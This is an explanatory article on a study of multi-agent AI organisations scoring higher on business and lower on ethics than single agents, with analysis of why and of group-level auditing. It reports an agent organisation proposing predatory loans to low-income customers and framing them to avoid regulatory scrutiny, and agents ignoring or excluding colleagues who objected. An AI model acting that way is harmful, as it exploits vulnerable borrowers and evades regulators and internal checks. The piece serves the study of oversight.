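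Each solution received a score from 0 to 1 for the business goal and another for ethics, on a separate scale for each task. In all 12 tasks, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than a single agent. In one task, a regional bank asked for ways to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35. These business scores don't mean that the organisation's solution would make eight times the profit.

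The single agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, recognised that targeting the bank's most profitable customers would be predatory lending and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' financial health. An organisation of agents running the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically. It also planned to reduce regulatory scrutiny by presenting the scheme as wider access to credit. The lender Countrywide Financial paid a $335 million fine for a comparable strategy.

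Organisations didn't always do worse than single agents. In a task about sepsis in intensive care, many of their solutions scored about the same, though some scored higher on profit and lower on ethics. In this task and the loan task, organisations also found solutions with high ethics scores and middling business scores, which Shen and colleagues think may be desirable in practice. The organisations seem to have explored a wider range of plans, including some better ones.

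### What divided information would also predict

Shen and colleagues saw two main problems inside the organisations. The software teams split each project into parts that agents solved separately, and no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system. In the consultancy, agents did narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, without considering the client's overall problem. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations.

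The first problem does not require a new theory of agency. Suppose one agent looks up low-income areas, another designs a loan that refinances automatically, and a third plans how to deal with regulators. Each task could look harmless by itself, but an agent that saw all three might refuse to do them. Human firms have the same problem, which is a familiar reason for making somebody responsible for the whole project.

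Ignoring objectors can have a large effect even if every agent is well aligned. Suppose each agent independently objects to a harmful plan 90% of the time. The table shows how often the plan goes ahead under three rules.

| Agents | One willing agent is enough | A majority must accept | Every agent must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
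| 9 | 61% | 0.09% | One in a billion |

Adding agents makes a harmful plan more likely if the team can bypass objectors, and much less likely if any agent can veto the plan. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so the real figures would be closer to 10% under every rule. But the example shows how a group can be less ethical than each of its members without having any goal of its own.

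The study therefore supports the part of the multi-scale view that matters most for testing, that checking each agent separately doesn't show the group is aligned. Opus 4.1 had a perfect ethics score on the loan task when it worked alone. The study gives much less support to the stronger claim that the organisation is a new agent with its own aims. If divided information is the cause, showing every agent the complete plan and the ethical goal should remove most of the gap. If the group has its own aims, it should find ways around such changes, for example by replacing agents that object. Leaving objectors out of conversations looks a little like this, but agents focused on narrow tasks might ignore any message that didn't help them finish.

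Shen and colleagues also varied the size of the organisations, their structure (flat, hierarchical, hub-and-spoke or random) and the share of agents with adversarial prompts. Of these, only the share of agents with adversarial prompts had an effect, and the choice of model mattered much more. These results are awkward for the view that the arrangement of the parts is what matters. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1, but Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically tested for safety when acting as an agent, showed much smaller gaps in ethics on the consultancy tasks. Better training of individual models may therefore carry over to groups, at least in part. Anthropic has since released several newer models, which may behave differently.

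Models from other companies also showed smaller gaps, but they started with lower ethics scores, so their scores had less room to fall. The ethics score measured how well a solution followed Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. Other companies didn't train their models on it, so their low scores may partly reflect different values rather than worse ones.

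### One firm, several verdicts

Shen and colleagues judged the organisation's final output by one standard of ethics, but different specialists might judge the same organisation differently. An economist could call a firm run entirely by AI agents aligned because it obeys market rules, responds to prices and makes money for its shareholders. A decision theorist could agree if the firm's agents pursue their stated objectives. Someone who studies cooperation might find that the firm is driving its competitors into a dangerous race. A biologist might see a system so efficient that it has no reserves, and expect the first serious shock to destroy it.

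Some alignment researchers conclude that a firm can be both aligned and misaligned, depending on what kind of agent an observer takes it to be. They make the same point about ant colonies, which economists can describe as markets where the strength of a scent trail acts as a price, biologists as single organisms, and cognitive scientists as systems that store and process information. Each description developed because it helped its field make predictions. Researchers at Google DeepMind have likewise argued that whether something counts as an agent depends on the frame of reference. The proposed next step is to map how these descriptions developed, as biologists map the descent of species. This map might show which descriptions share enough assumptions to combine safely and which would conflict if applied to the same firm.

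This is a proposal for research, and part of the puzzle has a simpler answer that doesn't require a special concept of agency. Alignment is a relation between a system and someone's interests, so a firm can serve its shareholders while harming the public. The economist and the student of cooperation can both be right because they have different people in mind.

The argument is stronger when the people and the standard stay the same but the unit being tested changes. In the lending example, an auditor checking whether borrowers are safe might approve every agent's task when examining each separately, but would reject the finished proposal. An overseer therefore has to specify whose interests count and where the system begins and ends, and may need to repeat the test for single agents, teams and the whole firm.
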